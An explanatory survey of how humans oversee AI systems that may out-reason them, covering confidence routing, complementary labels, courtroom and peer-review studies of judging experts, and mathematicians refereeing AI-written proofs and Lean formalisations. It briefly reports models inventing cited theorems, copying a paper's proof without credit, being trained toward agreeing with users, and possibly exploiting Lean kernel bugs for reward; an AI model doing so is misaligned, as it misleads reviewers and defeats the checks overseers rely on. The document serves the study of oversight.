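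Several of the same researchers had found little gain in that earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It compared GPT-5 mini with more than 420 participants on 1,886 items, including science questions, long stories and conversations with possibly deceptive assistants. On the test items used for routing, the model scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952, and the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. The opportunity was also smaller, at 8.9%, and on the deception tasks the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

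Xu and colleagues tried assistance only on the items where the model was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. Most of the improvement came on items the model had got right, and the 5-point rise on the others could be due to chance. Splitting tasks into smaller questions helped with stories and factual searches but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

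### A case where routing worked

Routing did work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study in which the model's confidence was a better guide. The researchers built a model that searched the web and rated AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 sampled ratings that matched the most common one. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

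On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed, with people right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the model's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

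Showing raters only the model's evidence raised accuracy further. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did better when the model was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations improved from 71% to 79% when it was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, like a debate without replies, made no clear difference either way. Using the majority verdict of raters who had seen only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

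This suggests that an overseer should ask for the system's sources before its conclusion. Shi and colleagues also propose recording a person's own answer before showing them any advice, though they did not test this.

By a later round, raters from the same pool had improved with practice from 75% to 83% accuracy without assistance. Routing items to them still improved overall accuracy, bringing it to 90.3%, but the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An overseer using such a system would need to keep testing whether its assistance still helps.

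### Specialists who can only rule answers out

The raters in these studies tried to answer each question in full. On some questions, no single person knows enough to do that, but many people can rule out one possible answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) showed how to use such judgments to score and improve an AI system.

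Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients with chest pain, and the cause is always the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles. For each patient, the overseer picks one of the four at random and asks a specialist in it whether it is the cause. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the answer. If not, the overseer has a complementary label, which only rules out one answer.

Suppose the overseer collects 300 such rejections, and in 30 of them the system had named the cause that the specialist ruled out. If the specialists are reliable, they never rule out a right answer. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being ruled out, because the overseer was equally likely to have asked about any of the three wrong causes. The overseer can therefore estimate that about 90 of the 300 answers were wrong, an accuracy of 70%, without anyone needing to know the correct diagnosis for any of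 these patients.

In general, if there are *K* options and a share *q* of the system's answers escape rejection, the estimated accuracy is

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

In the example, *q* is 0.9 and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The estimate becomes a training signal when a developer uses it to compare versions of the system. If a second version has only 20 answers rejected on the same 300 patients, its estimated accuracy is 80%. The developer keeps it, makes new variants and scores those with the same labels. But each estimate is typically off by 4 or 5 points with 300 labels, so the second version's lead could be luck.

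Rejections carry less information than answers, so the overseer needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* ordinary labels when the system's accuracy is *A*, the overseer needs

*n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*)

rejections. That is nearly four times as many in the chest-pain example. Yin and colleagues also used a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, on which the model was right only about 22% of the time. There the overseer would need about 65 rejections for every ordinary label.

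The estimates were tested on questions with known answers. On American medical licensing questions, 300 rejections gave an average estimate of 92.7% across three runs, the same as the score from the full answer key. On a ten-option test, the average was 1 point off, but the estimates varied by about 12 points from run to run. Combining a few ordinary labels with many rejections gave steadier estimates, which were off by an average of 1.4 points across five tests, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone.

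Yin and colleagues then used the rejections to guide two existing programs that automatically design AI workflows by repeatedly proposing and scoring designs. The resulting workflows outperformed the hand-designed ones the team tested, reaching 47% on graduate-level science questions, 88% on mathematics and 69% on sorting medical abstracts by disease. This comparison doesn't show how much better the programs would have done with a full answer key.

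Yin and colleagues also tried both the raw share of answers that escaped rejection and the corrected accuracy for each search, and reported whichever did better. With one of the programs, the choice changed the science score by 5 points and the medical score by 6. They attribute these differences to extra noise in the corrected figure. But the correction only stretches the scale without changing the order of the designs, so chance, or how the program responds to scores that look different, may be a better explanation.

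An overseer who wants to check one particular answer can ask the specialist directly about the cause the system named. One question is enough if the specialist can reliably say yes or no. The advantage of asking about randomly chosen causes is that the same labels can score any number of systems, including ones that don't exist yet.

No specialist took part, which is the main gap in the evidence. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the known answers, so none of them were wrong. Real specialists would sometimes reject a correct diagnosis, for instance when a heart problem looks like indigestion. In the chest-pain example, if they did so in 5% of the cases in their own field, a system that was 70% accurate would appear 67% accurate, and one that was 98% accurate would appear 93% accurate. Most of the second system's rejected answers would be correct.

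## How courts and journals judge experts' reasoning

In the chest-pain example, the overseer simply trusted the specialists. Courts and scientific journals have to decide whether an expert deserves that trust. Jurors are usually laypeople, while journal reviewers usually work in the author's field, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much knowing the subject helps an overseer.

### What a novice can go by

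The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), examined how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice therefore knows less and reasons less well than the experts, at least within that subject.

Suppose the man who takes lithium asks two pharmacists about ibuprofen, and one says it is safe while the other says it isn't. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice in this position might use:

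- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials, and what other experts think of them
- interests or biases that could distort their views
- their track records

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't confirm the premises and, Goldman adds, is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Good everyday reasoning doesn't always solve this. The man could see that a drug's lack of effect on lithium doesn't make it safe at any dose, but he may not know whether three small trials are enough to call a drug safe.

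If a layperson watches two pharmacists argue, and one rebuts every point the other makes without ever getting a reply, the layperson has some reason to think the first one knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because practice and coaching can produce them too.

Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Let *H* be a claim that two experts, *X* and *Y*, both believe. On learning this, the novice should multiply the odds that *H* is true by

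[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

Here P(*X* | *H*) is the probability that *X* believes the claim if it is true, and P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) is the probability that *Y* believes it if it is true and *X* believes it. Suppose *X* would believe the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is 4, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If *Y* is equally reliable and judges independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the novice should move to 94%. If *Y* believes whatever *X* believes, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%.

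Goldman shows that *Y* doesn't have to be a perfect follower for this to happen. If *Y* agrees with *X* 60% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second ratio is still 1, and even a thousand such followers would add no evidence for the claim.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle, arguing that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds whenever followers are equally likely to agree with true and false claims, but real followers may not be. A follower who first checked the leader's record gives the novice a little evidence that the leader is reliable.

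Credentials also depend on agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A bias that affects a whole field can therefore corrupt both its credentials and its consensus, and a novice would have trouble noticing.

An individual expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits and 5% of the reports funded by drug companies. The difference is large enough to make a reader cautious, though companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs. Medical Xpress (2013) reported an experiment in which forensic experts rated the same kind of offender differently depending on who they thought had hired them. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to see a greater risk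 of reoffending.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic fixed it. But a juror can't look up how often a witness has been right, and many experts answer questions that never get such a clear test.

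### The Daubert standard

American courts try to spare jurors some of this work by having a judge screen experts first. From the 1920s, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In 1993, the Supreme Court changed the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera explains the ruling in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. It requires judges to decide whether an expert's evidence is relevant and reliable, and suggests that they consider:

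- whether anyone could test the theory and show it to be false
- whether other scientists have reviewed the research for publication
- how often the method gives wrong results
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

The judge can weigh other factors, and later rulings extended the standard to all expert testimony. Peer review and general acceptance are forms of agreement among experts, while an error rate is the track record of a method instead of a person. The Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect jurors from bad science that the judge let through.

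Few judges seem to have understood the more technical factors. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state court judges, who overwhelmingly supported their role in screening expert evidence. Only 5% clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and only 4% understood error rates clearly. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, which a judge can establish without understanding the science.

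An error rate is easy to misread. If juries have convicted every defendant a forensic examiner testified against, he can conclude only that juries believed him, not that his method is never wrong. In a survey reported in CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods. Laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners underestimated them by much more, so working with a method evidently doesn't guarantee knowing how often it fails.

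### Judges who are strict but not discerning

Surveys can't establish whether judges would notice a flaw in an actual piece of research. For *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000), Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist planned to testify about her own experiment. She had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behavior toward women at work. Different judges read different versions of the experiment. One was sound, and the others each had one flaw:

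- It lacked a control group, so nobody could tell how the men would have behaved without the material.
- It had a confound, which is some other difference between the groups that could explain the result.
- The experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result.

The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

About 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the flaws nor publication affected that figure. Most judges were strict enough to exclude even the sound experiment. Judges with scientific training rated the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but training made no difference to ratings of the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias.

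Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera, in which judges were more lenient than in the earlier one and no better at telling reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. The researchers gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a summary of a case in which a psychologist had tested someone's intelligence. The test was either highly reliable or unreliable, and in one version the psychologist already expected a particular result. Judges admitted the testimony at high rates in every version. Attorneys rated the unreliable test lower, but this didn't affect whether they would try to exclude the testimony.

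In an earlier study that used the sexual harassment case, 95% of attorneys said they would move to exclude the other side's expert, regardless of the quality of the research. They also questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. A judge who hears an objection in nearly every case learns almost nothing from the objection alone.

Judges and jurors may also rely too much on other safeguards to catch flawed evidence. Kovera and McAuliff found that judges' decisions to admit evidence were correlated with their views on how well jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts would deal with flaws. Mock jurors have been less critical of research when it was presented in a trial than when they read it elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed the judge had checked it.

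### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Cross-examination has helped mock jurors account for simple flaws, such as a missing control group, when a lawyer's questions drew attention to them. But questions about unreliable tests did not help the 192 mock jurors in Chorn and Kovera's trial simulation. In one version, the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations could have made the results invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need extra help. The mock jurors still judged her evidence about as favorably as sound evidence.

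An opposing expert can make jurors better at telling sound testimony from flawed testimony, or merely more skeptical of both, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose half of all expert testimony is sound, and jurors start out believing 70% of the sound testimony and 60% of the flawed testimony. The table shows how each change would affect what they believe.

| | Sound testimony believed | Flawed testimony believed | Share of believed testimony that is sound |
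|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| Jurors become more skeptical | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Jurors become more discerning | 70% | 40% | 64% |

Jurors reject the same amount of flawed testimony in the last two rows, so an experiment that used only flawed testimony could not distinguish them. In one such mock trial, all 155 participants encountered invalid evidence about hair samples. An opposing expert led to more acquittals, but the trial did not test whether the same expert would have turned jurors against valid evidence.

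In a 2008 experiment, Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert of varying quality testified for the defense. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing prosecution expert. They became skeptical of both experts and convicted more often, whether or not the defense expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed the research methods. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) had tried several ways to improve the use of opposing experts in a simulated murder trial, and thought they might help but needed more testing.

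The debate experiments with hidden stories had better results, perhaps because the judges could see verified quotations. Jurors listening to two psychologists have nothing comparable to check. They also know, or should know, that a lawyer can usually find an expert who disagrees, so the presence of an opposing expert is weak evidence that the original one is wrong.

In one experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, jurors became more sensitive to the quality of research when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through a study's flaws and explain how each undermined its conclusion. The result suggests that jurors can follow a methodological criticism when someone explains it step by step, even though they rarely come up with one themselves.

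These experiments probably understate what real courts can do. Participants often worked from short written materials, and the judges could not question the expert. Kovera also worked on most of the studies, so more studies from other groups would be useful.

### Putting the experts in the same conversation

Expert witnesses traditionally testify one after another, sometimes days apart. Concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers also call hot-tubbing, brings them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2012), a law firm, describes how it works:

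1. The experts from one discipline take the oath at the same time.
2. The judge leads a discussion between them.
3. The experts can question one another.
4. The lawyers join in when the judge allows it.

This way, the two pharmacists could quickly find out whether they disagreed about what ibuprofen does to the kidneys or only about whether a single tablet matters. The judge would hear each answer alongside the other expert's response, instead of trying to remember it.

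The procedure developed in Australia, and English courts have been able to order it since April 2013. The main English evaluation is the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). According to the law firm Stewarts, the Council concluded that the procedure improved the quality of expert evidence, focused attention on the real disputes, saved court time and helped judges decide. Elliott, in *Hot-tubbing*, saw little evidence that the procedure had achieved one of its original purposes, reducing costs.

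Mondaq notes that the Council's findings came from a survey of judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. People who find a procedure clearer may well be right, but a survey can't establish whether judges reached more correct decisions, because in most trials nobody has a ground truth to compare them with. Earlier experiments also showed that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so judges' satisfaction is fairly weak evidence of better decisions.

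*Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) did not find that concurrent evidence made experts less partisan, even though each expert has to face a colleague who can spot an exaggeration. Experts who initially favored the prosecution or the defense kept favoring it whichever format they testified in, and their bias did not fade as the case went on.

### Errors planted in journal articles

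Jurors and judges may miss flaws because they lack scientific training. Researchers can test this on journal reviewers, who usually have such training, by adding errors to a paper and counting how many the reviewers report.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. In *Peer review*, an editorial about the experiment, Smith (1997) reports that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected the number found.

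Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

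Training helped reviewers slightly and briefly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. Both figures come from a single study of 418 reviewers, probably the same *BMJ* trial, and Cochrane has little confidence in them. According to a summary of the trial published by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection, but as with the opposing experts, this does not necessarily mean they had become better at telling good work from bad.

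The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. The most commonly reported error was biased randomization, in which the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a way that could favor one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors overall. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomization.

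Planted errors might also differ from the ones authors make, but evidence from ordinary papers is no more reassuring. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials.

In the earlier example of a 20-step argument, a reader who caught 80% of faulty steps raised the share of sound arguments among those accepted from 36% to 81%. A reader who caught only 30%, roughly the rate for *BMJ* reviewers, would raise it to just 48%. Research papers are not chains of equal steps, but the comparison suggests that the benefit of step checking depends heavily on the catch rate, which overseers seldom measure.

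Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each find an average of 2.58 errors out of nine would together find about 64% of them if every error were equally easy to spot. If each reviewer instead had a 70% chance of spotting each of three errors and an 8% chance of spotting each of the other six, the average per reviewer would be the same, but three reviewers would together find only about 47%. A fourth and fifth reviewer would mostly report the obvious errors again.

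Most of these reviewers could presumably have explained why biased randomization is a problem, but they failed to find the flaw or failed to mention it. Finding a flaw takes time, attention and a reason to be suspicious, in addition to the reasoning needed to recognize it once someone has pointed it out. The jurors who understood a visual demonstration were in a similar position. An overseer who reasons better than an AI system may therefore still approve its mistakes, and might do better with a list of specific suspected errors to check, provided the list includes the real ones.

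How closely reviewers check a study can also depend on things unrelated to its quality. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical faculty and research psychologists read short descriptions of flawed studies. Each study came in two versions that differed only in the importance of the topic, such as heart disease or heartburn. When the topic was important, they were significantly more likely to overlook the flaws and more willing to recommend publication. An overseer may be similarly lenient with an AI system's most exciting results, which are often the results that most need checking.

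### How AI systems differ from human experts

Goldman's five kinds of evidence apply to AI systems, but some become stronger and others, such as agreement between experts, become weaker. Two pharmacists may have trained at different schools and seen different patients, so each has some chance of noticing the other's mistake. Two copies of one model are close to Goldman's blind followers, even if they never communicate. Models from different companies are more independent, but they may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages.

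Credentials are also less informative about AI systems than about people. A pharmacist who passes a professional exam can almost certainly read a label and count tablets, so a pass is evidence of many abilities the exam doesn't test. A model can pass the same exam and then miscount the objects in a picture. An overseer therefore can't assume that a system has the ordinary abilities of a human expert with the same score.

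Human experts have fees and reputations to protect, and a court can ask who is paying them. They can also lose their license or face prosecution for lying under oath, whereas an AI system has no license to lose. Its developer's commercial interests may shape its answers, as in the paracetamol brand example, and training can make it agree with users or argue persuasively for any assigned side. A user would have trouble learning about these influences by asking the system.

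AI systems are much easier to question than expert witnesses. A witness has limited time and remembers earlier answers, while an overseer can ask a model the same question in a hundred separate conversations. The overseer can also change one detail in a medical question, such as the patient's age, and see whether the advice changes as it should. Doing this with human experts would take a hundred doctors who had not spoken to one another.

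Track records may be the greatest advantage that people overseeing AI have over jurors. A hospital could test a model on a thousand questions about drug interactions whose answers are already known, while a juror can't test a witness on a thousand old cases before the trial. The test questions would have to resemble those that patients really ask. Someone would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer released a new version, because an updated model may make mistakes that the old one did not, whereas a pharmacist who was careful last year will probably be careful this year.

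## How mathematicians review AI-written proofs

Mathematicians can test an AI system on problems they have already solved, and they can review its proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. They did both in 2026, while AI systems went from failing most research-level problems to settling questions that had been open for decades. The same community therefore oversaw systems that reasoned worse than its members did and, a few months later, systems that reasoned better in some respects.

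### First Proof's first round

In February 2026, an 11-person team launched First Proof, a test of whether AI systems can contribute to research mathematics. The team picked ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger theorem) from papers its members had written but not released, so no system could find the proofs online. Anyone then had a week to attempt the problems.

Howlett (2026) reports in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the best publicly available models had proved only two of the ten problems in the team's own tests. During the week, groups that had several models check one another's work solved one more. OpenAI and Google each posted answers to all ten problems. Five of OpenAI's and six of Google's seemed right, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies at least partly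 solved as many as eight problems.

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that nobody graded these answers formally and that some were nearly impossible to vet. Howlett describes two kinds of error that were easy to miss. A model would rely on a false premise by treating a real result as stronger than it was, or it would make a crucial bad inference deep inside a tedious calculation. An expert who looks in the right place can catch either error, but the models had produced thousands of pages, most of them worthless.

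Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team, said that no human who knew what the words meant would make some of the mistakes they saw. Fluent writing, like a high exam score, is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, so a referee can't skim the routine steps of an AI-written proof.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in June, in which the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited specialists to grade the results. Each of four systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs from academic teams that call public models many times to improve on a single answer.

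Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 solutions. Each solution was labeled with a random animal name, so the referees did not know which system had produced it. Two or three referees read each solution and could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. The organizers then gave each solution a single verdict and counted "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" as passes.

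| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. ProofCouncil passed six and lost another to a technical fault in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which used the same underlying model, had an essentially flawless solution to that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others. The organizers therefore find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed seven without the fault. Momus also had technical trouble, so its score may understate what it can do.

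The grades measure mathematical correctness, so a correct proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", whatever its other flaws, even if it credited its sources badly. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had published a proof of a closely related result. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, and even used the same labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately.

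The failed solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest one. They would attribute it to "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the result. Three cases illustrate how much a referee needed to know to catch this:

- For a geometry problem from Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and easily derived the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the problem itself, so the logic was fine.
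- For a problem about a randomly changing system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real theorem that holds "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions, as if it held everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference.
- For a problem in combinatorics, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, but after much discussion they had only some ideas for proving it.

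Someone who knows little geometry could probably have caught the first error by comparing the quotation with Guth's paper. Catching the second requires knowing why "almost" matters there, and the third was hard even for the specialists. The harnesses had tried to check their own citations, evidently without much success.

On the problem about the randomly changing system, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. But even correct proofs could take hours to decipher. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called grading them a "painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Barkallah and colleagues used these referees' reports to test their modular proof checker. First Proof's third round, released in October, includes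 the burden of reading an incorrect proof in its evaluation, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

### The ten results of August

By then, AI systems had moved on to unsolved problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version the same day, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) recount in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. An internal model had found the arguments, and people had written them up with a model's help. The internal model then translated the results into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

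Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on these results. No confirmed mathematical error in any of the main results survived in the reports. The audit is careful about what this means, and separates four findings that a reviewer might make:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference
- an unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks enough justification
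- an omission that a reader can fill in without changing the claim
- incomplete verification, where nobody has checked deeply enough to judge either way

Chapter 8 proves a bound on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several analytic passages were too compressed to check, but did not find a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki mark the chapter "verification incomplete" rather than average the two opinions.

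In Chapter 6, the mistake was the reviewer's. In an early report, the reviewer objected to a condition in a proof about quantum games. The manuscript's formula used the probability that a round is lost, written as a letter with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read the formula as using the probability that the round is won. Like the man who trusts a false statement about ibuprofen, the reviewer had reasoned well from a false premise, and withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page.

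The audit is not independent evidence, because Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project, contributed to the Chapter 6 report and used AI to help write the audit. The 18 reports may have come from fewer than 18 reviewers, and three of the ten results had only one report each. In several reports, reviewers checked only selected calculations and accepted the rest.

Work by other mathematicians also supports these results. Chapter 7 concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given point. OpenAI's proof shows that it is hard even to approximate the solution within a factor of *n*^(1/400), where *n* is the number of dimensions. A later paper extends this to almost *n*^(1/8). If the stronger theorem is right and uses the same definitions, the weaker one must also be true, and nobody has to read OpenAI's proof to know it. Two other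 papers used the method of Chapter 3 to construct new examples, which would hardly have been possible without understanding the method.

The contrast with February probably overstates how much more reliable the systems had become. First Proof's organizers chose the problems in advance, while OpenAI chose which results to publish. Kallel and El Louadi point out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems its model had attempted, so readers could not calculate its success rate.

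### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Nobody could have read the whole collection in a day, so the share withdrawn by then, 0.4%, is not a reliable estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors.

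Reviewing all 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release would take about 1,100 days of specialist work at the rate of a June review, in which 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of specialist time for each. The June solutions were at most 12 pages long, so longer manuscripts could take more time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

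About 45% of the manuscripts in the collection came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. A computer can do much of the checking for the manuscripts that include Lean code.

### What Lean guarantees

A Lean proof is written as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. The kernel is small so that people can audit it. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong.

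Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof without the lapses of attention that human reviewers can have in long calculations, and it can't accept a hard step because the surrounding ones look competent. An AI system also can't rely on an invented theorem that it attributes to an earlier paper, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did with Guth's paper, because Lean requires a proof of that theorem too.

A proof can compile in Lean and still be incomplete. Lean has a placeholder, useful for unfinished work, that makes it accept a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit in which 19 of 44 compiled proofs relied on this placeholder. Careful users search for placeholders and list every assumption, or axiom, that the proof depends on. OpenAI's ten August proofs contain no placeholders and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also set them up so that anyone can recheck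 them with a second, independent kernel.

The kernel itself may have bugs. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let the kernel accept an invalid proof, and that AI systems may exploit such weaknesses if doing so earns them reward. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. When the post appeared in November, nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to the October release.

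With those precautions, Lean has become the normal way to support a major AI result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also formalized its September solution of the famous Navier–Stokes problem in Lean.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that it means what the system claims. Suppose a system claims to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem by finding three whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. Lean would correctly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³, but the theorem is about *positive* whole numbers, and the formal statement omitted that condition.

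Real mismatches between the formal statement and the intended one are subtler. The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and the project to formalize it was one of the most careful of its time. One bound in the project was π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the region. Kallel and El Louadi cite a later criticism that the constant *c* could differ from one packing to another, while the intended statement required a single *c* for all of them. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

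Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of OpenAI's August release a person would have to read to check for such mismatches. Because Lean checks the proofs, the person would only have to read the files that state what the proofs establish. Those files take up 55.6 KB, while the proofs take up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much. The statement for Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, is 223 lines long.

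But those short files contain 218 custom definitions. Many people have examined the definitions in Lean's large shared library, but OpenAI's model often wrote its own instead. The statement for the closest vector problem has 40, including a new definition of a computer. A reviewer who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare each of these with its standard meaning. OpenAI's own records describe the files as "agent-reviewed", so AI systems seem to have done the reviewing.

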